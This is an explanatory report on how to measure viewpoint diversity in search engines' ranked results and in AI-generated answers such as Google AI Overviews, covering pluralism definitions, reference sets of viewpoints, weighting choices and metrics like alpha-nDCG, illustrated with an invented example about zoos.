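# Measuring viewpoint diversity in generated answers and ranked search results

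## Ranked lists, generated answers and what counts as a viewpoint

In web search, viewpoint diversity is the range of positions on a disputed question, with the reasons behind them, that a reader can find in what a search system returns. For most of the history of web search, the system returned a ranked list, which shows separate pages in order, usually ten at a time. A generated answer is one text that a language model writes in reply to a question, with or without cited sources. Since 2024, Google has placed a generated answer, the AI Overview, above the list for many searches, and chatbots often return an answer with no list.

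An evaluator can measure diversity in a ranked list by labelling each page with a viewpoint and recording the page's rank. A generated answer has no ranks, and its viewpoints appear together in the same paragraphs and sometimes in the same sentences. Comparing the two requires definitions that apply to both.

### How each is made, and what it leaves to the reader

Google says it produces its ranked list in three stages. Programs called crawlers download pages from the web. Indexing software then analyses them, groups pages with similar content, picks one page to represent each group and stores the result in a database. When someone types a query, the engine looks up matching pages and orders them by estimated quality and relevance, using hundreds of factors that can include the reader's location, language and device. Pages drop out at every stage. Google's description includes no step that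 checks whether the results agree with one another.

AI Overviews start from the same index. Google names two techniques in its guidance for site owners. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system fetches documents first and a model writes its answer from them. In query fan-out, the model also writes several related queries and runs them at the same time. For a question about fixing a lawn full of weeds, it might search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals and ways to prevent them. The answer therefore draws on more than one search, which may be part of why Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) found in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* that nearly 30% of the domains cited in overviews were missing from the first page of results for the same query. The model writes a single text and the system attaches links to it, typically about eight.

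Readers of a ranked list choose which pages to open, decide how far down the list to go, and weigh one page against another. When a system generates an answer, it selects and weighs the sources itself, and the reader can either accept the text or check it. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, call this a shift from navigation to synthesis.

Few readers click through to the sources cited in a generated answer. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, recorded where 900 US adults went after each Google results page through March 2025. On pages with an AI Overview, people clicked one of its cited sources on about 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to those pages, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview. That comparison is observational, and searches that trigger an overview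 may differ from those that don't. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, addressed this with an experiment in which a browser extension silently removed the overview for a randomly chosen group of volunteers and moved the results up to fill the gap. On searches that would have triggered an overview, people who did not see it clicked through to outside sites 0.61 times per search on average, compared with 0.38 times, or 38% less, for people who did.

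Even with the overview hidden, the average search led to only 0.61 opened pages. It is therefore generous to assume a reader who opens four results and compares them, although these averages cover every kind of search, and people may well read more on a question they know to be disputed. Readers also learn something from titles and snippets without clicking. Still, a count across all ten pages measures the diversity a reader could find, and most readers will encounter less.

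### How often readers get an answer

Published rates for AI Overviews range from under 10% to 97%, mostly because researchers tested different queries. Xu and colleagues found overviews on 13.7% of 55,393 queries that trended on Google in the United States over 40 days in March and April 2026. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found them on 51.5% of 5,000 queries from ORCAS, a public collection of real users' searches, in December 2025. The same team found overviews on only 8.1% of trending queries that month, so the gap between the two studies isn't evidence that Google cut back over the winter.

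Trending queries are an unusual sample. Just over half of Xu's concerned sport, but excluding the sports queries raises the overview rate only to 17.8%. The shortness of the queries probably matters more. People following a news event tend to type a name or two, and two-word queries, which made up 41% of the sample, triggered an overview just 3.4% of the time. Only about one query in thirteen was phrased as a question. Of those, 64.7% triggered an overview, compared with 9.5% of the rest.

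Google's AI overviews also appear less often for recent topics. Grossman and colleagues found them on 4.8% of queries that had begun trending within the past five days and 12.7% of older ones. The analytics firm Newzdash found them on 5.38% of breaking-news queries and 60.51% of health queries, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Show Less Often For Breaking News* (2026).

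Phrasing seems to account for only about ten points of Xu's 55-point gap between questions and other queries. When Grossman's team ran 1,000 questions and then the same questions reduced to keywords, the rate fell from 86.2% to 76.5%. The rest of the gap presumably reflects what people are asking about when they write a question.

The two teams found very different rates of overviews on political queries, but they tested different kinds of query, so both results can be true of the same system. Xu and colleagues got overviews on 7.5% of trending political queries, which were about whatever was in the news that day, and took this as a sign of editorial discretion that Google does not disclose. Grossman and colleagues got them on 93.8% of their political queries, all of which asked what a particular member of Congress or election runner-up is known for. Such queries are fairly long questions,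 answered mostly with biography that changes slowly, so they have every feature that raises the rate. Neither study's political queries give the rate for disputed policy questions, where viewpoint diversity matters most. Grossman's set of 1,000 debate questions, such as whether the law should protect LGBT rights, comes closer, and the team found overviews to be frequent there.

*Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figure. Its queries came from MS MARCO, a collection of searches that people had made on Bing. About two thirds of the sampled queries were about general knowledge, for which overviews are common everywhere.

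| Study | Period | Queries | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | March 2025 | All Google searches by a panel of US adults | 18% |
| Aral and colleagues | 2025 | Fixed set of queries, run for the US | 67% |
| Grossman and colleagues | December 2025 | Real-user queries (ORCAS) | 51.5% |
| Grossman and colleagues | December 2025 | Trending queries | 8.1% |
| Agarwal and Sen | January–February 2026 | All Google searches by US desktop users | 42% |
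| Xu and colleagues | March–April 2026 | Trending US queries | 13.7% |
| Li and colleagues | June–July 2026 | 499 English queries from MS MARCO | 97.0% |

The rate also changes over time. Aral and colleagues ran identical queries in 2024 and 2025, and the US rate rose from 42% to 67%, a change that can only have come from Google. For ordinary searching in 2026, the best guide is probably Agarwal and Sen's 42%, because it is based on searches people actually made. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) reports similar figures from industry trackers, with Similarweb at about 43% of all queries in July 2026 and Semrush at about 48%. Goodwin's *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (2026) reports a smaller share for AI Mode, Google's conversational search interface, which accounted for 6.8% of searches in Similarweb's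 October data.

### Viewpoint, stance, aspect and claim

The question "Should zoos exist?" is useful for separating four terms that are easily confused. *Assessing Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results Using Ranking Fairness Metrics* (Draws, Tintarev and Gadiraju, 2020) uses it to show how one might score a ranked list.

A *stance* is only the direction of a position: for, against, mixed or neutral. Draws and colleagues grade it on a seven-point scale from −3 to +3. On the topic of zoos, for example, a page in favor of closing them all immediately scores −3, and one in favor of opening more scores +3. They score a page 0 if it expresses no opinion, gives a balanced overview of the arguments, or is irrelevant, so the most informative page in a list can get the same score as a useless one.

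A *viewpoint* is a stance together with the reason given for it. Draws and colleagues use the word more loosely, for either a stance or the reason behind it. Two people may both want zoos closed, one because captivity harms animals and the other because the money would do more good in wild habitats. They share a stance but hold different viewpoints, so a reader who reads only one of them misses an argument.

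An *aspect* is a subtopic or sense of the question, and people need not disagree about it. Aspects of the zoo question include how zoos breed endangered species and what a zoo needs to get a licence. The three fan-out searches about the weedy lawn are also aspects. A system can cover every aspect of a subject and still present them all from one side.

A *claim* is a single statement taken from a longer text to be matched or counted. Xu and colleagues broke 7,491 overviews into 98,020 claims, about thirteen each, by splitting compound sentences and replacing pronouns with the names they stood for. "Some zoos breed endangered animals for release" is a claim. A defender of zoos would lead with it, but an opponent could concede it and still argue for closure, so finding it in a text does not show which viewpoint the text contains.

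The numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator scores a ranked list or an answer against a list of viewpoints called the reference set, which here contains five viewpoints on zoos, V1 to V5. The ten results express, in order, V1, V1, V2, V1, V3, V2, V1, V4, V3 and V2. The generated answer is 250 words long.

| Viewpoint | Share of the public | Places in the ranked list | Words in the answer |
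|---|---|---|---|
| V1: keep zoos for conservation | 40% | 1, 2, 4, 7 | 120 |
| V2: keep zoos for education | 25% | 3, 6, 10 | 60 |
| V3: close zoos because captivity harms animals | 20% | 5, 9 | 40 |
| V4: turn zoos into sanctuaries | 10% | 8 | 0 |
| V5: close zoos and spend the money on wild habitats | 5% | none | 0 |
| A view outside the reference set | – | none | 30 |

Real pages often argue for two of these viewpoints at once, and a sentence about breeding programmes might belong to V1 or V2. Giving each page a single viewpoint is a simplification that follows Draws and colleagues.

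The answer looks passable if it is scored by stance alone, because it covers both directions, with 180 words for keeping zoos and 40 for closing them. But a stance score misses the absence of V4 and V5. V4 is also hard to place on a for-and-against scale. Its supporters want to keep the institutions and end the exhibition, so two careful coders could disagree about whether it is mixed or opposed. The opening words of an answer are not a reliable guide either. Grossman and colleagues found that 33.4% of AI Overviews on debate questions began with an affirmative or negative reply, and such an answer may still set out both sides later.

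Where a viewpoint appears in a ranked list matters, as well as whether it appears. Draws and colleagues stress that readers' attention falls off quickly with rank. An item's *exposure* is the attention it is likely to receive at its rank, so V4 in eighth place has far less exposure than V1 in first.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Even if an evaluator has labelled everything correctly, what a good system should do with five viewpoints is still an open question. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), a paper on building AI systems for people whose values differ, defines three kinds of pluralism, and a system can have one without the others.

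*Overton pluralism* means presenting all reasonable viewpoints together. The name comes from the Overton window in political science, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. For a question *x*, the window *W(x)* is the set of all reasonable answers, and a model is Overton-pluralistic if its output for *x* equals *W(x)*. This condition is demanding because the output must contain every reasonable answer and no others. Evaluators usually split it into two scores: *coverage*, the share of a reference set of viewpoints that the output contains, and *validity*, the share of the output's viewpoints that belong to the reference set.

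Sorensen and colleagues apply the definition to a set of responses and add that a single response can meet it by synthesising the whole set. The definition is useful for comparing formats because one can treat ten search results as a set of responses and hold them to the same standard as one written answer.

A model has *steerable pluralism* if it can answer a question from a requested perspective, such as a school of philosophy or a particular value, and reflect that perspective faithfully. An evaluator can check each response separately, but has to look at the range of perspectives the model can adopt to measure its pluralism, because each response may be one-sided by design.

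A model has *distributional pluralism* with respect to a population if it gives each response as often as that population would. If asked the zoo question a hundred times, such a model would argue for V1 about 40 times and for V5 about five times. Because a single answer can't show this, an evaluator has to ask the question repeatedly and compare the resulting distribution with survey data, using a distance measure such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

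A single answer can have Overton pluralism, while steerable and distributional pluralism only show up across many answers. A perfectly distributional model would give most people who ask about zoos exactly one viewpoint each, so someone who asks once would learn of V3 only if their answer happened to express it. A perfectly Overton-pluralistic model would give everyone the same five viewpoints every time, so a distributional test would find no variation. Overton pluralism is the relevant kind for a person who asks a question once and reads the reply. Sorensen and colleagues see distributional pluralism as crucial where a model stands in for a population, for example in testing a survey before fielding it.

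Distributional pluralism requires a target population, which is hard to choose for a general-purpose assistant. Overton pluralism requires someone to decide which views are reasonable, and if they decide badly, the result is false balance, with a fringe position presented as equal to a well-supported one. To address this, Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has. They also suggest using polls to decide which views to include, with a minimum level of support.

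In the zoo example, whether the list or the answer passes depends on the minimum support a view needs to count as reasonable. At 5%, the ranked list fails because it lacks V5, and the answer fails because it lacks V4 and V5. At 10%, V5 drops out of the window and the list passes, although its results are unchanged. At 15%, V4 drops out too. The answer then contains every reasonable viewpoint, but the list includes one outside the window, V4 in eighth place.

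## Drawing up the reference set of viewpoints

The zoo example started with a list of five viewpoints. In a real evaluation, someone has to compile that list, and every coverage score depends on it, because a system isn't penalized for omitting a viewpoint that is missing from the list.

A complete list of viewpoints is rarely available. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) use curated lists when they can't enumerate every valid answer. For example, when they asked models to write about a famous physicist, the models mentioned about 6% of the physicists listed on a Wikipedia page. No such list exists for opinions about zoos, so evaluators have to build the set from expert categories, from what members of the public write or vote for, or from the output of models. Each of these sources leaves out some people's views.

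### Expert label schemes

Experts can fix the categories before anyone looks at the topic. In *Comprehensive Viewpoint Representations for a Deeper Understanding of User Interactions*, Draws, Inel and colleagues (2022) adapted a scheme from communication science that labels each text with a stance, on the seven-point scale from −3 to +3, and with *logics of evaluation*, the general kinds of reason behind the stance. A text can have several of the seven logics, each of which rests on a different idea of what makes something good. The statements about zoos below are invented.

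| Logic | What counts as good | A statement about zoos |
|---|---|---|
| Inspired | What is true, divine or amazing | Seeing a live elephant fills children with wonder |
| Popular | What people want | Families love a day at the zoo |
| Moral | What is fair and humane | Keeping animals in cages is cruel |
| Civic | What is legal and accepted | This zoo has broken its licence conditions |
| Economic | What is profitable or creates value | The money would do more good elsewhere |
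| Functional | What works | Captive-bred animals rarely survive release |
| Ecological | What is sustainable and natural | Breeding programmes keep species alive |

Any logic can support either side. Draws and colleagues give the example of two people who support feminism, one because women deserve fair treatment and the other because empowering women helps the economy. A stance label groups them together, as it does V3 and V5 in the zoo example, but labeling their logics as moral and economic distinguishes them. *From Argumentation to Deliberation* (2025) similarly criticizes for-and-against tags in argument mining, the automatic extraction of arguments from text, because the tags divide arguments into a couple of groups without showing why the members of a group agree.

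The logics do not depend on the topic, so an evaluator can use them on a new question straight away. Draws, Roy and colleagues (2023) applied them to web pages in *Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results*. A page that supports school uniforms because pupils like them and get better grades might score +2 for stance and be labelled with the popular and functional logics.

However, the scheme can only capture differences its designers anticipated. Two quite different moral objections to zoos get the same label, and V4 still has no obvious place on the stance scale. On some topics, the logics barely distinguish between viewpoints. In a sample of 16 tweets about atheism, all were labelled with the inspired logic.

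People also find the logics hard to apply. Draws's doctoral thesis, *Understanding Viewpoint Biases in Web Search Results* (2023), reports agreement between labellers as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Crowd workers who labelled 169 tweets reached 0.69 for stance but no more than 0.23 for the logics. Two experts who labelled 34 of the tweets reached 0.84 for stance. On the logics, they agreed perfectly about ecological reasons and moderately about moral ones (0.58), but scored below 0.07 on the other five. Some of the disagreement is probably oversight, since workers who saw a tweet a second time often added or dropped a logic and kept the rest. Tweets are also very short, and a full web page gives a labeller more evidence. Still, an evaluator who builds a reference set from these labels should expect the scores to change with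 the labeller.

It is also unclear how much readers notice the extra detail. Draws asked 90 people to compare two sets of tweets on feminism, one chosen for variety in both stance and logic and the other only balanced between for and against. Of these people, 56% thought the first set more diverse, which is not significantly different from half. He found a significant preference (61%) in a larger sample, but only after excluding one pair of sets in which his method had picked mostly extreme tweets.

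### What the public writes and votes for

Debate sites are a convenient source because their users have already sorted arguments into for and against. The best known is probably Kialo, where users arrange arguments in branching trees. *PerSpectra*, a benchmark that combines Kialo's arguments with Reddit discussions, describes the site's material as too concise and detached from natural discourse. The contributors are people who like formal argument, so other people's views are likely to be underrepresented, as are views that don't answer the question as posed.

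Another approach is to ask a sample of the public. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, recruited 1,208 people in the United States and gave each person three of 60 questions. For each question, participants wrote a short statement of their view, then voted on at least ten statements by other participants. An algorithm grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. This method is useful because the participants decide which views belong together, whereas software that compares wording might group "zoos save species" with "zoos don't save species".

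However, the sample for any one question is only about 60 people, so a view that 5% of the population holds would have about three supporters, which is barely enough to form a group. A view that 1% holds would be missing from more than half of such samples. The samples also exclude people outside the United States and people who don't speak English.

Online discussions provide views from more people for less money. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) broke the comments in about 1,200 Reddit threads into single claims for *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*. A peer reviewer objected that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and ideologically skewed. The researchers agreed to acknowledge this and present their results as specific to the platform.

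Votes and ratings also cover only the viewpoints that respondents are shown, as Wu and Bodhwani (2026) note in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. Recruiting a more varied group of voters doesn't help if the statements they vote on are all alike.

### Asking a model, and pooling what the systems produce

The easiest way to get a list of viewpoints is to ask a language model for one. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) did this carefully in *Narrowing the Horizon*. They gave each of 29 models 64 paraphrases of a request for solutions to the climate crisis and sampled 50 replies to each paraphrase. Another model extracted key terms from the 92,800 replies. The researchers sorted a sample of the terms into topics by hand and used software to assign the rest, which produced 48 topics. Their baseline for what later training removes was a set of base models, which have been trained to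 predict text but not to act as assistants.

Peter and colleagues acknowledge the limits of that baseline. A base model compresses its training data, which is already a filtered version of human knowledge, so comparing other models with it probably understates how much is missing. The baseline also does not show whether a topic is valid. Views that people seldom write down online are likely to be absent from the start, and asking a model will not reveal views that models in general tend to omit.

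Pooling has the same weakness. Researchers who test search engines have long used it to avoid judging the whole web. They collect the documents that the competing engines return, judge those, and treat everything else as irrelevant. For viewpoints, the evaluator would combine every viewpoint the compared systems produced into the reference set.

In the zoo example, the ranked list would contribute V1 to V4, and the answer would contribute the view outside the original set. The list and the answer each contain four of the five viewpoints in this pooled set, so both score 80%. Against the original set, the list scored 80% and the answer 60%. V5 is no longer counted because neither system produced it. Validity is now 100% for both, because anything a system produces joins the set automatically.

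A reference set pooled from eight models would have missed nearly a third of the viewpoints held by participants in a study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues. The participants rated how well the models' answers represented their own views, and average coverage was only 0.69 even when a viewpoint counted as covered if any one of the models covered it. The true share missed may be smaller, because an answer can mention a view without satisfying its supporters, and the researchers counted a viewpoint as covered only if the people who held it gave the answer an average of at least 4 out of 5.

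Pooling is more useful as a supplement. An evaluator can start from a source independent of the systems under test, then check the pooled output for viewpoints that source missed. The unlisted view in the zoo answer might be a mistake or a sixth viewpoint that the original list should have included.

### How finely to divide the viewpoints

Two evaluators who collect the same material can get different scores if one draws finer distinctions between viewpoints. Suppose an evaluator merges V1 and V2 as reasons to keep zoos, and V3 and V5 as reasons to close them. The ranked list contains all three remaining viewpoints, so its coverage rises from 80% to 100%, while the answer's rises from 60% to 67%. The gap between them grows from 20 points to 33, though neither text has changed. If the set contained only "for" and "against", both would score 100%.

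Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, measured coverage at two levels in the same texts. They took 1,500 Goodreads reviews of each book, using 1,000 to build the reference set and holding back 500 for comparison. Software split the reviews into sentences and grouped sentences with similar meanings. Each group counted as an aspect, such as the quality of the ending. The researchers then sorted the reviews into five groups with similar mixes of aspects, which they called perspectives. They had five small models from 2024 and 2025 review the same books, and checked how many of the human aspects and perspectives appeared at least once.

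The highest coverage of aspects came from Gemini 2.5, when each prompt asked it to write as a different invented person. Its reviews covered 97.9% of the aspects but only 33.8% of the perspectives, while held-out human reviews covered 97.6% of the perspectives. Together, Gemini's reviews mentioned nearly everything that human reviewers mention, but mostly in one or two standard combinations.

| Model, writing as invented people | Aspects covered | Perspectives covered |
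|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 97.9% | 33.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.2% | 38.4% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 75.6% | 39.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 69.1% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.5% | 50.4% |

The two measures rank the five models in exactly opposite orders. Perspective coverage varied widely between books, with standard deviations of 13 to 20 points, so the order of neighbouring models may be due to chance. Even so, the choice of measure changes which model ranks as most diverse, from Gemini on aspects to GPT-4.1 on perspectives.

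Fewer categories usually make high coverage easier, as in the zoo example. Here the five perspectives were harder to cover than the far larger set of aspects, because a single sentence can cover an aspect, but a perspective depends on the emphasis of a whole review. Coverage therefore depends on how much text each label applies to, as well as on the number of labels. Majer and colleagues scored large sets of reviews, so their percentages don't show how much a single answer would cover. Their perspectives are also looser than viewpoints as this report defines them, because a perspective doesn't have to take a side.

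The level of detail also affects systems that select viewpoints. *How Different, or Different How?* (2026) describes a dialogue system that shows people views unlike their own. The researchers changed how the system represented stance but kept its selection rule fixed, and found that the representation determined which differences the system could act on. They tested the system on one contested issue with 63 participants.

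The right level of detail depends on the purpose. A workable rule is to separate two viewpoints if someone who holds one would object to the other as a statement of their position. By that rule, V3 and V5 should stay separate, because a person who thinks captivity is cruel would not accept an argument about budgets as a substitute. V1 and V2 are a closer call, since many people who like zoos would give both reasons.

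### Which views belong

Some of the collected viewpoints may be false or held by almost nobody. Sorensen and colleagues deal with this by distinguishing *correct* answers from *reasonable* ones. An answer is correct if someone can verify it conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority of people from varied backgrounds would agree with it. A reasonable answer needs less proof or less agreement. Designers can add their own restrictions, for example for safety. Sorensen and colleagues suggest polling people in two rounds, first to collect and group their replies, then to see which groups of replies have enough support. An evaluator could also list unreasonable answers and check whether a response contains any of them.

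Used alone, the test of a reasonable answer allows any falsehood that enough people believe, so the objection from false balance applies. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a classification of the ways news can mislead, traces false balance to a well-meant habit of giving both sides, which suits opinions but not facts that anyone can check. One of its examples is a commentator who accepts that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii but says it is fine for others to keep questioning it. A coverage score could make false balance worse. If an evaluator puts "Obama was born in Kenya" in the reference set because many people believe it, every answer that leaves it out loses marks.

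Before applying the other tests, an evaluator should check that the question has no single established correct answer, because Sorensen and colleagues intend the set of reasonable answers for such questions. Draws, Roy and colleagues did this by choosing topics that science can't settle: atheism, intellectual property rights and school uniforms. Poole-Dayan and colleagues likewise looked for questions that factual recall could not resolve.

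Choosing the questions carefully doesn't remove the problem, because viewpoints on questions of value often rest on factual premises. V1 assumes that zoos help to conserve species. If the evidence went against that, many people would still hold V1, and a fair account of the debate would have to include it. The evaluator can keep the viewpoint in the set and check the accuracy of its factual claims separately. Some factual questions are also unsettled, and including more than one answer to them is not false balance. Fane and Surdeanu, in *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, collected 1,139 disputed factual claims from Wikidata, a public database. For these claims, the answer can depend on which sources and authorities one recognises.

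Sorensen and colleagues concede that current models are bad at stating how much support each view has. Stating it accurately may not be enough either. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* cites research in which false claims swayed an audience despite an accompanying fact-check. For settled facts, it seems safer to leave the false view out of the reference set.

Another objection is that the evaluator's politics influence the reference set. Someone has to decide what counts as settled, how many supporters are "significant" and whose opinions to poll, and people on different sides will want different answers. In the zoo example, whether the answer passed depended only on the cut-off. Wu and Bodhwani add that the set depends on who proposed the viewpoints, who judged them defensible and how the evaluator handled disagreement among those judges. Of the 70 works in their survey, only four met their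 criteria for measuring Overton pluralism against the views of real people. All four used a general population, with no separate set for a particular country or subgroup.

Polling leaves less of the decision to the evaluator, who still chooses the population and the cut-off. Poole-Dayan and colleagues accept this and call their scores "situated measures, not universal truths". Giving opponents an equal say may help. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) groups people by their position on the issue, where earlier work grouped them by party, and looks for responses that the opposing groups approve of. An evaluator could ask the same groups to approve the reference set. Sorensen and colleagues grant that pluralism may never be completely neutral but argue that it is still a fairer response.

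The objection is sound, but it applies at least as strongly to the alternatives. A developer who trains a model to write one answer also must decide which views are worth including, usually without writing them down. If an evaluator publishes the reference set, a critic can add or remove a viewpoint and recalculate the scores.

### Equal weights and weights by prevalence

Once the set is fixed, the evaluator has to decide whether to weight all viewpoints equally or by how many people hold them. Poole-Dayan and colleagues calculate coverage both ways. They found six viewpoints on whether the government should tighten gun control or protect broad rights to own guns. In their example, a response covers only two: that laws should be stricter, which about 61% of participants held, and a mixed position, which about 5% held. Its coverage is 2/6, or 0.33, with equal weights and 0.66 with weights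 by prevalence.

The choice interacts with all of the evaluator's earlier decisions. The table shows coverage in the zoo example under several versions of the reference set.

| Reference set | List, equal | Answer, equal | List, prevalence | Answer, prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 to V5 | 80% | 60% | 95% | 85% |
| V1 merged with V2, V3 with V5 | 100% | 67% | 100% | 90% |
| V1 split in two, with both halves in the list and the answer | 83% | 67% | 95% | 85% |
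| V5 removed for lack of support | 100% | 75% | 100% | 89% |

Scores with equal weights are more sensitive to how the reference set is drawn up. Splitting V1 in two raises both of them, even though opinions about zoos are the same. Wu and Bodhwani make the same point about combining the outputs of several models with equal weights, where dividing one perspective in two can increase its influence. With prevalence weights, the two halves of V1 share its 40% and the scores don't change. Including or excluding a rare viewpoint of borderline reasonableness also has less effect.

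Prevalence weights gain that stability by giving less weight to the views of small groups. An answer that gave only V1 and V2, the two arguments for keeping zoos as they are, would contain no criticism of zoos but score 65% by prevalence and 40% with equal weights. An answer that gave only V3, V4 and V5 would score 35% and 60%, even though it leaves out what most people think. In Poole-Dayan and colleagues' data, covering only the most popular viewpoint on each question would score an average of 0.52 by prevalence, but 0.17 with equal weights.

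Draws, Roy and colleagues choose equal shares on the basis of deliberative democracy, the theory that citizens should reach decisions by weighing arguments from all sides. Their ideal list of search results has the same proportion of pages at each of the seven stances, and a balance of logics within each stance. This goes further than giving equal weight to views people are known to hold, because it reserves space for every stance whether or not anyone takes it. By contrast, the peer reviewer of Mundada and colleagues' paper argued that an Overton window should reflect how common a view is, and that the paper's method mostly recorded whether a view was present.

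Equal weights seem the better default for a reader who wants to find out what the arguments are, combined with a minimum level of support to exclude fringe positions. The reader probably knows the majority view already and has more to gain from the others. A second score weighted by prevalence is also useful, since a low score shows that a system has left out something most people believe. Prevalence weights require a survey of the relevant population, because an expert scheme doesn't give the share of people who hold each view, and a set of Reddit comments gives only the shares among those who posted.

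## Scoring a ranked list

Once the reference set and its weights are settled, the quickest score to compute for the ranked list of zoo pages is coverage, which is 80%. Coverage would still be 80% if the ten pages appeared in reverse order, but a reader who opened only the first four would then find all four viewpoints in the list instead of just V1 and V2.

Measures designed for ranked lists therefore take order into account. Some score a list higher when new viewpoints appear early. Others compare each viewpoint's exposure with a target share, or check whether pages with one viewpoint tend to rank above pages with another. These measures can give different results for which of two lists is better.

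### Rewarding new viewpoints

The oldest of these measures were built for aspects. Zhai, Cohen and Lafferty (2003), in *Beyond Independent Relevance*, wanted a search engine to return documents on as many subtopics of a question as possible. One of their 20 test topics asked for the uses of robots, and assessors had found 35 of them in newspaper articles, including spot welding and inventory control. *Subtopic recall* at rank *k* is the share of the known subtopics that appear somewhere in the first *k* documents:

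$$\text{S-recall}(k) = \frac{|s(d_1) \cup s(d_2) \cup \dots \cup s(d_k)|}{n}$$

Here *s(d)* is the set of subtopics in document *d*, and *n* is the total number of subtopics. If viewpoints take the place of subtopics, this is the coverage of the first *k* pages. For the zoo list, coverage is 0.4 at rank 3, 0.6 at rank 5 and 0.8 from rank 8 on.

Whether a recall of 0.6 at rank 5 is good depends on the topic, because on some topics a single page covers many subtopics. Zhai and colleagues therefore added *subtopic precision*, which divides the smallest number of pages that could reach a given recall by the number the list needs to reach it. Four well-chosen zoo pages could reach a recall of 0.8, but the list needs eight, so its subtopic precision at that recall is 0.5.

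Neither measure penalizes repetition directly. The pages at ranks 6 and 7 of the zoo list repeat V2 and V1, and replacing them with blank pages would change neither score. Zhai and colleagues also proposed a version that adds a penalty for each page and for each subtopic on it. It makes no difference here, because every page with one viewpoint gets the same penalty.

*α-nDCG* gives partial credit for repetition. Clarke, Kolla and colleagues (2008), in *Novelty and Diversity in Information Retrieval Evaluation*, built it from nDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain), a standard measure that adds up the value of each page, counts lower ranks for less, and divides by the total for the best possible order. Their change was to make a page's value depend on the pages above it:

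$$G(k) = \sum_i J(k,i)\,(1-\alpha)^{r_i}, \qquad \text{DCG} = \sum_k \frac{G(k)}{\log_2(1+k)}$$

*J(k,i)* is 1 if the page at rank *k* contains viewpoint *i* and 0 otherwise, and *r<sub>i</sub>* is the number of higher-ranked pages that contain viewpoint *i*. With α at 0.5, the first page that contains V1 scores 1, the second 0.5, the third 0.25 and the fourth 0.125. The ten zoo pages score 1, 0.5, 1, 0.25, 1, 0.5, 0.125, 1, 0.5 and 0.25. After the discount for rank, these scores add up to 3.07.

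The final score depends on which order the evaluator treats as the best possible. The best order of the same ten pages has a total of 3.29, so the list scores 0.93. If the evaluator assumes a pool with enough pages for all five viewpoints, the best total is 3.75 and the score falls to 0.82. The 0.93 measures how well the engine ordered the pages it returned, while the 0.82 also penalizes it for returning nothing on V5. A published α-nDCG score is hard to interpret without knowing which pool the researchers used.

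The score also depends on α. At 0, every repeat earns full credit, and the zoo list scores 1 against either pool. At 1, repeats earn nothing, and the list scores 0.86 and 0.75 against the two pools. Clarke and colleagues treat α as the probability that a page really contains what an assessor found in it. A second page is still useful because the first may have been mislabelled. In their tests, the text patterns used to find answers in documents were right 36% of the time, which suggested an α of 0.36. By the same reasoning, an evaluator with reliable viewpoint labels should set α close to 1.

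That may penalize repetition too heavily. Clarke and colleagues concede that seeing the same information twice can make a reader more confident that it is correct. Two pages that support V1 may also give different arguments for it, since a label records only that the viewpoint is present.

Rewarding novelty can change which search methods score well. Clarke and colleagues tested pseudo-relevance feedback, which adds words from the top results to the query and searches again. It scored higher than the ordinary search with α at 0, which gives no reward for novelty, but not with α at 0.5, presumably because the second search returned more results that repeated the same information.

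α-nDCG treats any two viewpoints as equally different, even when they take the same side. V1 and V2 both favor keeping zoos, so the zoo list's first criticism comes at rank 5. Swapping the pages at ranks 3 and 5 would move that criticism up to rank 3 but leave the α-nDCG score unchanged, along with subtopic recall at every rank. An evaluator who cares which side a viewpoint takes has to score stance separately.

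*Intent-aware* measures add weights. Agrawal, Gollapudi and colleagues (2009), in *Diversifying Search Results*, were dealing with ambiguous queries such as "Flash", which might mean the Adobe software, the hero Flash Gordon or an English village. They score the list once for each meaning, counting pages about the other meanings as bad results, then average the scores by how likely each meaning is:

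$$\text{NDCG-IA} = \sum_c P(c \mid q)\,\text{NDCG}(c)$$

In one worked example, a list scores 0.74 for a query meaning with a probability of 0.7 and 0.66 for one with a probability of 0.3. Weighting the scores by these probabilities gives an average of 0.72. The same averaging works with other ranking measures.

For the zoo list, the public's shares can serve as the probabilities. The list scores 0.93 for V1 alone, 0.54 for V2, 0.42 for V3, 0.32 for V4 and 0 for V5. The weighted average is 0.624. Reordering the ten pages could raise it to at most 0.631, because the pages cannot all come first. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the maximum is usually below 1 and that they know of no way to find it except exhaustive search.

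The order that reaches 0.631 puts all four V1 pages first, followed by V3, V2 and V4. A reader who opened the first four pages would find only one viewpoint, and α-nDCG against the same ten pages would fall from 0.93 to 0.89. NDCG-IA gives this order a higher score because its formula is based on the assumption that each person wants only one meaning. That assumption suits a search for "Flash", where a person wants either the software or the village, but someone who asks whether zoos should exist may want every viewpoint. Agrawal and colleagues note a similar limit in their method for choosing results, which would need a different objective for people looking for opinions on a product.

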